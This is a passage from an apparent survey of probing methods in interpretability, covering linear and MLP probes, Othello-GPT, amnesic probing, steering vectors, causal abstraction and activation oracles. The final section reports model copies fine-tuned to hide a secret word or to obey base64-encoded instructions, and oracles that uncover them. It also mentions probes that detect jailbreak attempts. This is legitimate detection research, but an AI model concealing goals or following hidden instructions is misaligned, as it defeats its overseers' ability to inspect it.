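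This is a good reason to use linear probes on the activations just before a linear last layer, but a weaker one in the middle of a network, where an MLP layer also reads the residual stream. Each unit in that layer starts with a weighted sum, but the layer as a whole can compute a product like p × s. Saurez and colleagues add that their argument may not hold for nonlinear steps such as the part of attention that determines which words to take information from. A linear probe's failure in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence about what the network can use there.

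A linear probe's success doesn't prove that it only read information, either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned to predict randomly assigned tags for 71.2% of words, and it had to learn the mapping from words to tags itself.

### The network's own next component

If the argument for linear decoders rests on what the next part of a network can do, a more direct approach is to copy that part. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose giving a probe the same architecture as the component whose access to information a researcher wants to measure. For a linear last layer, this gives a linear probe. For a very flexible component, the measured information approaches the mutual information that Pimentel had earlier defended as the goal of probing. In effect, the network's architecture determines the decoder family V.

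They applied it to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that see several words at once. A head multiplies the vector of word i by one matrix, K, and the vector of word j by another, Q. It then takes the sum of the products of matching entries:

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ).

A softmax over j turns these scores into weights wᵢⱼ. In an ordinary head, the weights set how much information word i takes from every other word. Pimentel and colleagues used them to predict which words are grammatically linked. A sentence's links form a tree, and the probe gives each tree a probability equal to the product of the weights along its links, divided by the sum of that product over all possible trees. There are far too many trees to list, but a theorem from graph theory gives the sum efficiently. The probe starts from random K and Q, has the same size as a real head, and learns from sentences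 annotated with their trees.

They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. These are the largest amounts that the probe could extract at any layer:

| Network | Layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained BERT, so training had put that information into a form that an attention head can use. The results were similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. When Pimentel and colleagues forced K and Q to be equal, as a popular syntax probe in effect does, the best result in English fell to 23 bits. A probe simpler than the component it stands for can therefore underestimate what that component could do.

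They then put BERT's own attention heads into the same formula, without further training. None of the heads produced weights that strongly resembled a syntax tree. Different heads may each handle a few kinds of link, but the 28.0 bits are still only an upper limit on what a head uses.

Under this principle, the probe has the same form as a component of the network but can have different weights. The network learns its weights from ordinary text, while the probe learns its weights from syntax trees and can use any K and Q. A researcher must also decide which component to copy. Copying an MLP layer would justify an MLP probe for black and white discs, because Othello-GPT's next MLP layer could also multiply p by s. It would also justify using an MLP probe to find agreement errors in a network that never compared subject with verb. Probes chosen this way can show what the network could compute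 in its next step, but finding out what it has already computed requires a narrower family.

### Decoders that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start from the fact that the numbering and scaling of a network's activations are partly arbitrary. Suppose two networks always produce the same scores for the next token. Let h and h′ be their final activation vectors, and L and L′ the matrices that turn these vectors into scores, so L′h′ = Lh for every input. If L′ has full rank, meaning that no direction in h′ is lost, another matrix can recover h′ from the scores, so h′ = Ah for some fixed matrix A. If the vectors also vary in every direction, A is invertible. When the last layer includes constants, h′ can also differ by a fixed shift b, which gives the affine map h′ = Ah + b.

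Nothing in the networks' behaviour distinguishes h from h′. Lee and Kondor therefore require that for every probe of h in a family, the family also contains one that gives the same scores from h′. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, so that it contains all sums and multiples of its probes and a fixed number of coefficients describes each probe. This second condition keeps probes weak. They prove that the only families of continuous scoring functions that meet both conditions, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of entries.

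The result excludes probes that depend on a particular choice of coordinates, such as one restricted to 50 terms. Using vectors of 64 entries, Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe and a probe limited to the 50 most useful terms, then applied 20 random changes of coordinates. They could convert the quadratic probe exactly to the new coordinates each time, with a largest error of about 10⁻¹¹. The restricted probe failed when its 50 terms were fixed in advance, with an average R² of −18.3.

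Symmetry alone doesn't exclude MLP probes. After a change of coordinates, a hidden unit that computes g(w · h + c) becomes g(w · (Ah + b) + c), which is a unit of the same kind with different weights and a different constant. An MLP probe with ten hidden units therefore still has ten after the change. Such probes fail the second condition, because the sum of two of them can require twenty units. But the low-rank quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor favour in their experiments don't form a linear space either, so much of the restriction on probes comes from limiting their capacity.

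The theorem also does not determine which polynomial degree to choose. In the two-coin problem, where a and b are each +1 or −1 and the label indicates whether they are equal, a linear probe got 50.1% right and a quadratic probe 100%. On harder tasks that required products of two to eight factors, polynomial probes one degree too low never did better than chance, while those of the right degree got at least 98.5% right. A quadratic probe computes the product ab in the two-coin problem just as an MLP probe does, and symmetry allows this.

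A family of probes can satisfy the symmetry argument and still compute the answer, as an experiment by Lee and Kondor shows. They trained linear probes on three small language models from the Pythia series to score 30 properties of individual words. They then combined the 30 scores for a subject with the 30 for a verb to predict whether the two agree in number. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On the largest model, with 410 million parameters, a linear combination reached 0.755 and a simple product 0.955. Each subject was paired with a verb from a different sentence, to guard against probes that merely recognise a sentence. The model had therefore never processed the two words together, so the probe must have made the comparison.

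Lee and Kondor also moved probes from one model to another. They trained eleven linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B for properties such as toxicity, then matched its activations to those of Mistral-7B on unlabelled text, keeping only the directions to which the probes respond. Without labels for Mistral, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.669 for jailbreak attempts and 0.972 for sentiment. On a network with random weights, five transferred probes scored between 0.51 and 0.63. A probe that transfers doesn't depend on the coordinates of one network, but it could still be computing the property from features of the text that both networks preserve.

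The symmetry holds exactly only at the last layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries. For example, one Othello network could store "mine" and "yours" in its middle layers while another that predicts the same moves stores "black" and "white". No affine map turns one description into the other, because the conversion requires multiplying by p. A linear probe for colour would therefore fail on the first network and succeed on the second.

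### Work saved

These proposals all restrict the form of the decoder. David Kirsh's *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) suggests looking at speed instead. Kirsh counts information as explicit if a system can extract it quickly, and being written down somewhere is not enough. For example, the last digit of a decimal number shows whether the number is even. In base 3, a reader has to add up all the digits, because the number is even exactly when their sum is. Kirsh's criterion would therefore count evenness as explicit in decimal but not in base 3, although both notations determine it.

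Speed also helps explain why a waterfall doesn't play chess, even though it goes through so many states that someone could match them to a chess program's moves with a suitable translation scheme. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that the translation would choose the moves, because consulting the waterfall would save no work. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, an equally good program that ignores it would need about the same time and memory.

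The same comparison works for a probe. Choose an acceptable error rate. Let C(x) be the cost of the cheapest decoder that achieves it from the network's input x, and let C(x, h) be the cost of the cheapest decoder that also has the activations h. The work saved is

C(x) − C(x, h).

The work saved can't be negative, because the decoder can ignore h. It also can't be much more than the work the network did to produce h, since a decoder with the input and the network's weights could run the same layers. Conditional probing with the input as the baseline is closely related, but it measures how much the activations lower the loss for a fixed family of decoders, whereas the work-saved test measures how much they reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed loss.

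This gives a sensible result in the earlier example about whether White can force a win in a chess position. A network that has stored the answer saves a decoder an enormous search, while one that has stored only where the pieces are saves it no work, even if it preserves its input perfectly.

The result depends on how we measure the work a decoder does. In Othello, each square a player can fill has at most 25 others in its row, column and diagonals, so a program that replays a 60-move game checks at most 1,500 squares. A linear probe that predicts all 64 squares from Othello-GPT's activations performs 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 multiplications. By number of operations, the probe does more work than the replay program.

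The comparison changes if we count only the steps that must run one after another. The linear probe's sums can all run at the same time, while a replay needs up to 60 steps in order, because each move changes which discs the next one can trap. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to replay the game. Othello-GPT has eight and, according to Nanda, has worked out the board by layer 4, so there is a shorter method than a replay. A decoder that uses the activations therefore skips only those few layers of work. The MLP probe for black and white skips them too, and adds only the single multiplication by p.

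The test works poorly when the last step takes little computation. In the earlier network that never compared subject with verb, the activations save nearly all the work of finding an agreement error, so the test gives almost the same result as for a network that did compare them. But that comparison may be the step that matters if the aim is to find out whether a model detected a contradiction.

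### Measuring against what the input gives away

The cheapest decoder is also hard to find. Researchers can rarely prove that no faster method exists, and Aaronson's claim about the waterfall is itself a conjecture. In practice, they can compare a probe with the best decoder they have for simple facts about the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this comparison with two reference points. The floor is the highest R² that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the highest that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's score becomes the share of it that the probe recovers:

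U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested the measure on transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends on its reported uncertainty and on a hidden quantity, how much the true effect varies between studies. Garg probed for a number that summarises the weights, and set the floor at the R² from predicting that number with the reported uncertainties alone. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 on data like the training data to 0.40 on data where the reported uncertainties mattered more. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share recovered was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it. The probe's R² therefore fell because the new data contained less information for it to recover, not because the representation had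 got worse.

The floor limits the information a decoder receives, while the work-saved test limits the computation it can perform. A strong enough probe could reach the ceiling even on a network that merely copied its input, so U indicates saved work only when the probe is weak. Garg also revisited claims from four well-known studies of language models, including the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

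As a rough baseline for Othello, a decoder that is given only the occupied squares, which follow from the list of moves, and guesses their colours is wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes for black and white were wrong 20.4% and 25.0% of the time, so their accuracy was little evidence that the network had computed the board state. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was wrong only 0.4% of the time, which is strong evidence that it had.

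### Later findings on Othello

Other researchers have confirmed that "mine" and "yours" are easy to read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for them succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and describes its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear direction for whether a disc has just changed colour. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was as high as 97.1%.

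However, the network doesn't rely only on the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network's predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where their probes recovered the whole board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares remain.

Later research has focused on the rules of Othello rather than the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on layer 5 can distinguish legal from illegal moves. The probes can also distinguish between moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. They then tried a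 detector that is not trained on labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, and compares the four turns before a move with the four that start with it. After an illegal move, the steps tend to be unusually short for that stage of the game. The detector is far from reliable, with an AUROC of about 0.68, but it is too simple to have worked out the rules itself. It may be responding to unfamiliar sequences in general rather than to broken rules.

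Cao and colleagues also discuss a study by Vafa and colleagues of a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. The network may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues infer that a probe can recover the board almost perfectly from a network that has probably memorised patterns in its training data. But Li and colleagues' probe results for a network trained on championship games are less clear-cut. Their best MLP probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for random games, and the network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Still, a decoder that recovers more than 90% of the squares saves a good deal of computation, even though the network doesn't always treat identical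 boards the same way.

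## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe can succeed on a property that has no effect on the network's output. A layer's vector has hundreds of entries, and later layers may not use much of the information in them, while a probe learns to use any trace of the property that helps it predict the labels. To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers have to change either the task the network learns or the activations themselves, then measure the effect on the probe or the output.

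### Properties the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task that didn't require a certain property, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varies in this set, knowing it can't help a network choose an answer. They made two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

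They trained four kinds of sentence encoder (networks that turn a sentence into one vector) on each set. For comparison, they trained the same kinds on equally large random samples of the full collection. They then froze the encoders and trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to predict the property. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences never occurred in its training sentences, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. The table shows the probe's accuracy, in percent, for an encoder that averages the vectors of a recurrent network. Guessing would give 50%.

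| Property | Varied in the encoder's training | Fixed in the encoder's training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four encoders and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 points. The fixed sets weren't perfectly uniform, because the rule for sorting sentences by tense matched existing labels only 89% of the time. But a few stray present-tense sentences are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

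Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense for the encoder trained on the full collection fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors, accuracy was still similar whether the training sentences varied in tense (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

Ravichander and colleagues also generated strings of the letters a and b, and trained networks to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a c, irrelevant to the answer, at a random position in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less accurately when the network's vectors were smaller. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one. This is only true if the probe can find the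 property, and Zhang and Li's linear probe failed to find a product that their network had learned.

### Deleting a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test a network that already exists. They delete a property from its activations and measure how much worse the network does its own task. Their network was BERT, which learns by predicting words in a sentence. For part-of-speech tags, the procedure has four steps:

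1. Train a linear classifier to predict the tag from BERT's activations.
2. Project the activations onto the directions that the classifier ignores. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces h with h − (h · w)w. The classifier's weighted sums are now zero for every word, so it can't distinguish the tags.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the commonest tag.
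4. Feed the result to the rest of BERT and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

The first three steps are an existing algorithm, iterative nullspace projection. Each round removes about as many directions as there are labels, so the 22 rounds needed for 12 coarse tags removed 264 directions.

Deleting that many directions could do damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also delete the same number of random directions. In a second check, they add a short vector that gives the true label of each word and retrain the output layer. If BERT's accuracy recovers, the lost label is enough to explain the damage. Their main experiment applied the procedure to the last layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The other figures are also in percent, except the number of directions:

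| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
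| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The coarse tags give the clearest evidence of use. Deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when the tags were restored. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure deleted almost all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. The probe could find the start and end of phrases much better than chance, but deleting that information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy.

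In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues repeated it with the word hidden, as in BERT's training, and accuracy was 57.7% before anything was deleted. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Deleting random directions instead gave 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word from context.

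Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with how much a property matters to BERT. They give a rank correlation of 8.5, presumably a percentage (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in size to be statistically significant. It also compares raw accuracies on tasks where guessing gives anything from 11% to 86%. Subtracting the share of the most common label from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the damage from removing the property to 0.77, although this may only reflect that more directions are removed for properties with many labels. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a network can leave a readable property unused, because it doesn't depend on comparing properties.

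Deleting a property can also show what the network uses it for. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, deleting coarse part-of-speech tags lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the deletion, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

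When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers and let the model process the visible words as usual, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers could apparently work out the tags again from the information that remained. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and Elazar and colleagues warn against assuming that it removes the abstract property.

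### Why deleting one direction isn't enough

Many researchers use a shorter version of this test, deleting only the direction the probe found. They treat a large drop in the network's accuracy as a sign that it needs the property, and a small drop as a sign that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually remains in the network after the deletion.

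Suppose a layer stores a binary property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the next layer reads the first entry, the network's accuracy collapses, and if it reads the second, nothing changes. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

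Jiang tested whether networks use what a probe finds, using small four-layer networks of five kinds, including transformers and recurrent networks. Each had to keep track of one of three things: whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), the result of a series of reorderings of three items, or how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang did four training runs for each combination of network and task, 60 in all. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of the runs. On brackets, the transformer lost almost a third of its task accuracy after the deletion, even though the new probe did as well as the original. On the other two tasks, the deletion lowered task accuracy by at most 4.9%, which looks as if the networks didn't use the property.

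Jiang then repeated the deletion until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. On parity and the reorderings, nine of the ten combinations lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. The networks therefore depended on the deleted directions, and the earlier small drops were a result of how Jiang first tested them. On brackets, deleting 100 random directions was itself destructive, so Jiang compared deletions of 32 directions instead. The transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy when the probe's directions were deleted and 4% when random ones were.

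The repeated deletion often reached its limit before it was complete. For one kind of recurrent network, a new probe still got 86% on parity, compared with 50% for guessing, so the measured damage may understate what a full deletion would do. In one run of Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention, the deletion was complete after 23 directions, and a new probe scored 51.4%. The network still solved parity, possibly because it kept the answer in a nonlinear form that linear deletion can't remove.

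Jiang recommends training a second probe after a deletion, which takes little work, before interpreting any drop in performance. If the second probe succeeds, the experiment shows only that the network is sensitive to one direction. This sensitivity also doesn't track the probe's accuracy across layers. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model that Jiang trained further on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

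### Directions that steer without being decodable

Conversely, a direction can change a network's behaviour even though standard decoders find nothing. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To make one for naming capital cities, Nadaf averaged a model's activations at the last token of 15 prompts that contained worked examples, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations for a new prompt can make the model give the capital.

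Nadaf compared this with the logit lens, a decoder with no trained parameters of its own. It applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time. Steering also had to succeed more than 10% of the time. The study covered twelve tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, or 72 combinations.

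Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens could decode an answer that steering couldn't bring out, but found only three. Both methods worked in 58 cases, only steering worked in ten, and neither worked in one. When steered, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens never got above 5.6%.

The logit lens is a weak decoder, so Nadaf tried stronger ones. The tuned lens, which first rescales and shifts the activations at each layer, closed only one of the gaps. (Nadaf's table for this check counts 14 gaps, not ten.) An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units did better. Nadaf tested it on words missing from its training data, and trained a control probe on the same activations with shuffled answers. The MLP probe had to beat the control by at least five points. It did so in five of the ten cases, in which the correct token was among its top ten this often,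 in percent:

| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Lead over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B instruct, first letter of a word | 8.1 | 91.2 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, capital of a country | 5.6 | 39.6 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, broader category of a word | 2.3 | 44.1 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct, first letter of a word | 4.7 | 49.3 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B instruct, capital of a country | 5.6 | 11.8 | 11 |

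The other five cases were first letters on the base version of Llama, synonyms on Mistral, and the usual colour of an object on three models. Nadaf calls them invisible to every decoder tried, but the evidence for this is poor in the case of colours. There are so few colour words that ten guesses cover most of them. On all six models, the MLP probe had the correct colour in its top ten at least 82% of the time, and the control did as well or better. The control prevented six false claims of success, but it scored so high that the test couldn't have detected a real success either. For first letters and synonyms, the probe learned from only about 70 different words, so its failure doesn't prove much.

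Steering can work at a layer even if the answer isn't present there. Function vectors worked best in early layers, often layers 2 to 8, while the lens usually found answers only near the end of the network. Nadaf interprets the vectors as instructions to carry out a task, because decoding them with the output layer gives mostly unrelated tokens. On this interpretation, an instruction added at layer 4 leaves the rest of the network to work out the capital. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the activations already contained the answer.

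### Swapping one variable between two runs

Deleting or adding a direction shows that it matters, but not what role it has. Causal abstraction is a way to test the more specific claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that certain parts of its activations act as the algorithm's intermediate variables.

A standard example is a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match or if neither does. One algorithm computes L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair matches, then answers "yes" if L and R are equal. For the input circle, circle, star, moon, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".

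To test whether part of a network's activations holds L, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on a second input whose first pair doesn't match, such as sun, tree, cup, cup, then copy that part of the activations into the run on the first input and let the remaining layers finish. In the algorithm, changing L to false makes L and R equal, so the answer becomes "yes". The swap succeeds if the network's answer also changes to "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

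Networks rarely store a variable in a few entries that hold nothing else, so researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that describes the layer's activation vector in new coordinates and reserves some of them for L. They make the swap in these coordinates, then use the inverse function to convert the result back into an ordinary activation vector. In most work the map is linear, usually a rotation.

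### Any algorithm, any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
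- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely preserve their input, which supports the second assumption. The third assumption can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce every token in practice.

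The theorem is a problem because the map can do all of the algorithm's work, leaving the network only to turn a vector into an output. Since the activations identify the input, the map can store one full description of the input in the coordinates reserved for L and another in the remaining coordinates. After a swap, the two descriptions belong to different inputs. The inverse map can use both to work out the algorithm's answer, then choose an activation vector that makes the remaining layers output it.

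Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. They therefore trained nonlinear maps made of invertible neural networks. On the four-item task, with a three-layer network, linear maps for L and R lost much of their accuracy at the third layer, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. A nonlinear map reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights. But for one algorithm, which only copies the first item into a variable, every kind of map stayed near 50%, which they attribute to the maps being too small.

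They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names occur in the same order the second time. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

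The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before, during and after that point, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

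They advise researchers to use linear maps if there is reason to think that a network stores a variable linearly, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, a trade-off that probing research never resolved. They also found that a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with other names, and conclude that a map should have to work beyond its training data.

### A defence of causal abstraction

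Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They see it as a stronger version of arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system runs any program if the rules of translation are loose enough. The argument that a waterfall plays chess is of the same kind.

They reply that even a contrived map gives its owner real control of the network. Anyone with the map can set a variable to any value the algorithm allows and know how the output will change. They are inclined to accept this as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm. But an algorithm can satisfy the definition without being a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

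Geiger and colleagues give an example of a circuit for the four-item task that has a node for L but none for R. Its second node computes the final answer directly from all four items. The answer is "yes" exactly when L equals R, so comparing the answer with L gives R. With a map that makes this comparison, the circuit counts as an implementation of the algorithm that computes both L and R. Setting L in the circuit, though, requires fixing the first node and rewiring the second to depend only on the last two items. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would say this circuit doesn't use the algorithm. R exists only because the map computes it, just as an MLP probe computes the product of two features that a network stores separately.

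Geiger and colleagues think linear maps are sensible when they capture something native to how the network works, since the resulting algorithm is then more likely to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would perform on altered versions of a task. They also expect that some systems will need other kinds of map.

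They add that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary maps "strikingly difficult" to identify. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but for most of the others, training found accurate maps even in random networks. The failure on unseen names supports their position better, because a map that works only for certain names doesn't describe a general procedure. Success on new inputs would be less conclusive, because a map that computes a simple rule can also generalise, as a small MLP probe can.

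### What a causal test adds

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition, and an intervention can test the second.

The third condition is a reason to look at the network's mistakes. Suppose a network for the four-item task wrongly treats a circle and an oval as matching. A decoder that reads out the network's comparison should also report a match, and changing the value it reads should correct the network's answer. A decoder that compares the shapes itself would report no match, so the two decoders differ exactly when the network is wrong.

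In the earlier example of agreement errors, a network stores a, whether the subject is plural, and b, whether the verb is plural, and an MLP probe detects errors perfectly by comparing them. If no later layer compares a with b, the network's output doesn't depend on whether they match. An interchange intervention for the variable "a differs from b" will then fail to produce the changes we would expect if the network detected errors. The intervention can therefore show that the network doesn't use the comparison, even though the probe's accuracy is perfect.

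Suppose that a later layer compares a and b, and that the network marks each sentence as correct or incorrect. A simple invertible map can replace the pair (a, b) with a pair that holds "a differs from b" and b. Changing the first value from "differs" to "agrees" and converting back sets a equal to b. The network then marks the sentence as correct, as the algorithm predicts. Every such swap succeeds, even though the network hasn't yet compared the two numbers at the layer being changed. If the researcher swaps only a, which a linear map allows, the result matches the algorithm only when both sentences have the same b. That happens half the time if singular and plural verbs are equally common.

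A causal test with the nonlinear map therefore correctly shows that the network's output depends on the comparison, but places the comparison in the wrong layer. To find the layer where the network makes it, the researcher has to limit how much the map can compute, just as with a probe.

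## Language models trained to describe activations

An MLP probe or an alignment map starts with random weights, so it has to learn from examples whatever it computes. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models as decoders, which take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. These models could already do arithmetic, recall facts and draw conclusions before they were trained on activations. Any of those abilities can produce a correct answer that the network under study never computed.

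### How an activation oracle works

Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 as LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on more varied tasks and named them activation oracles. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, the model whose activations it decodes. It works in four steps:

1. The target model processes a text. The researcher saves its vectors for one or more tokens at one layer, usually halfway through the network.
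2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer's number, one placeholder token for each saved vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. The oracle processes this prompt as far as its second layer. There, each saved vector v joins the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes an answer.

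The formula rescales v to the length of h. If h has length 50 and v has length 300, it divides v by six before adding it. One oracle can therefore accept vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a system prompt, the instructions that set how a chatbot behaves. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement was true. The rest gave the oracle the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and required it to predict the tokens just before or after them.

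Karvonen and colleagues took all the training activations from the unmodified target model, but for the main tests they used copies that had learned something extra in fine-tuning. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

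In another test, copies of Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow instructions encoded in their prompts in base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, which is true of the secret word. But a capable decoder that reconstructed the base64 string could decode the instructions without help from the target model.

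Another test, PersonaQA, used models that had learned six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as a favourite food. The oracle received only the activations for the words "My name is" and the person's name. It answered about 14% of questions correctly on the three open models, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Why limiting the decoder no longer helps

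Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure whether a probe can memorise random labels. An oracle with billions of weights almost certainly can, so the result would not show what it did with a particular activation. Limiting the training data doesn't help much either, because an oracle can answer a new kind of question without any examples of it.

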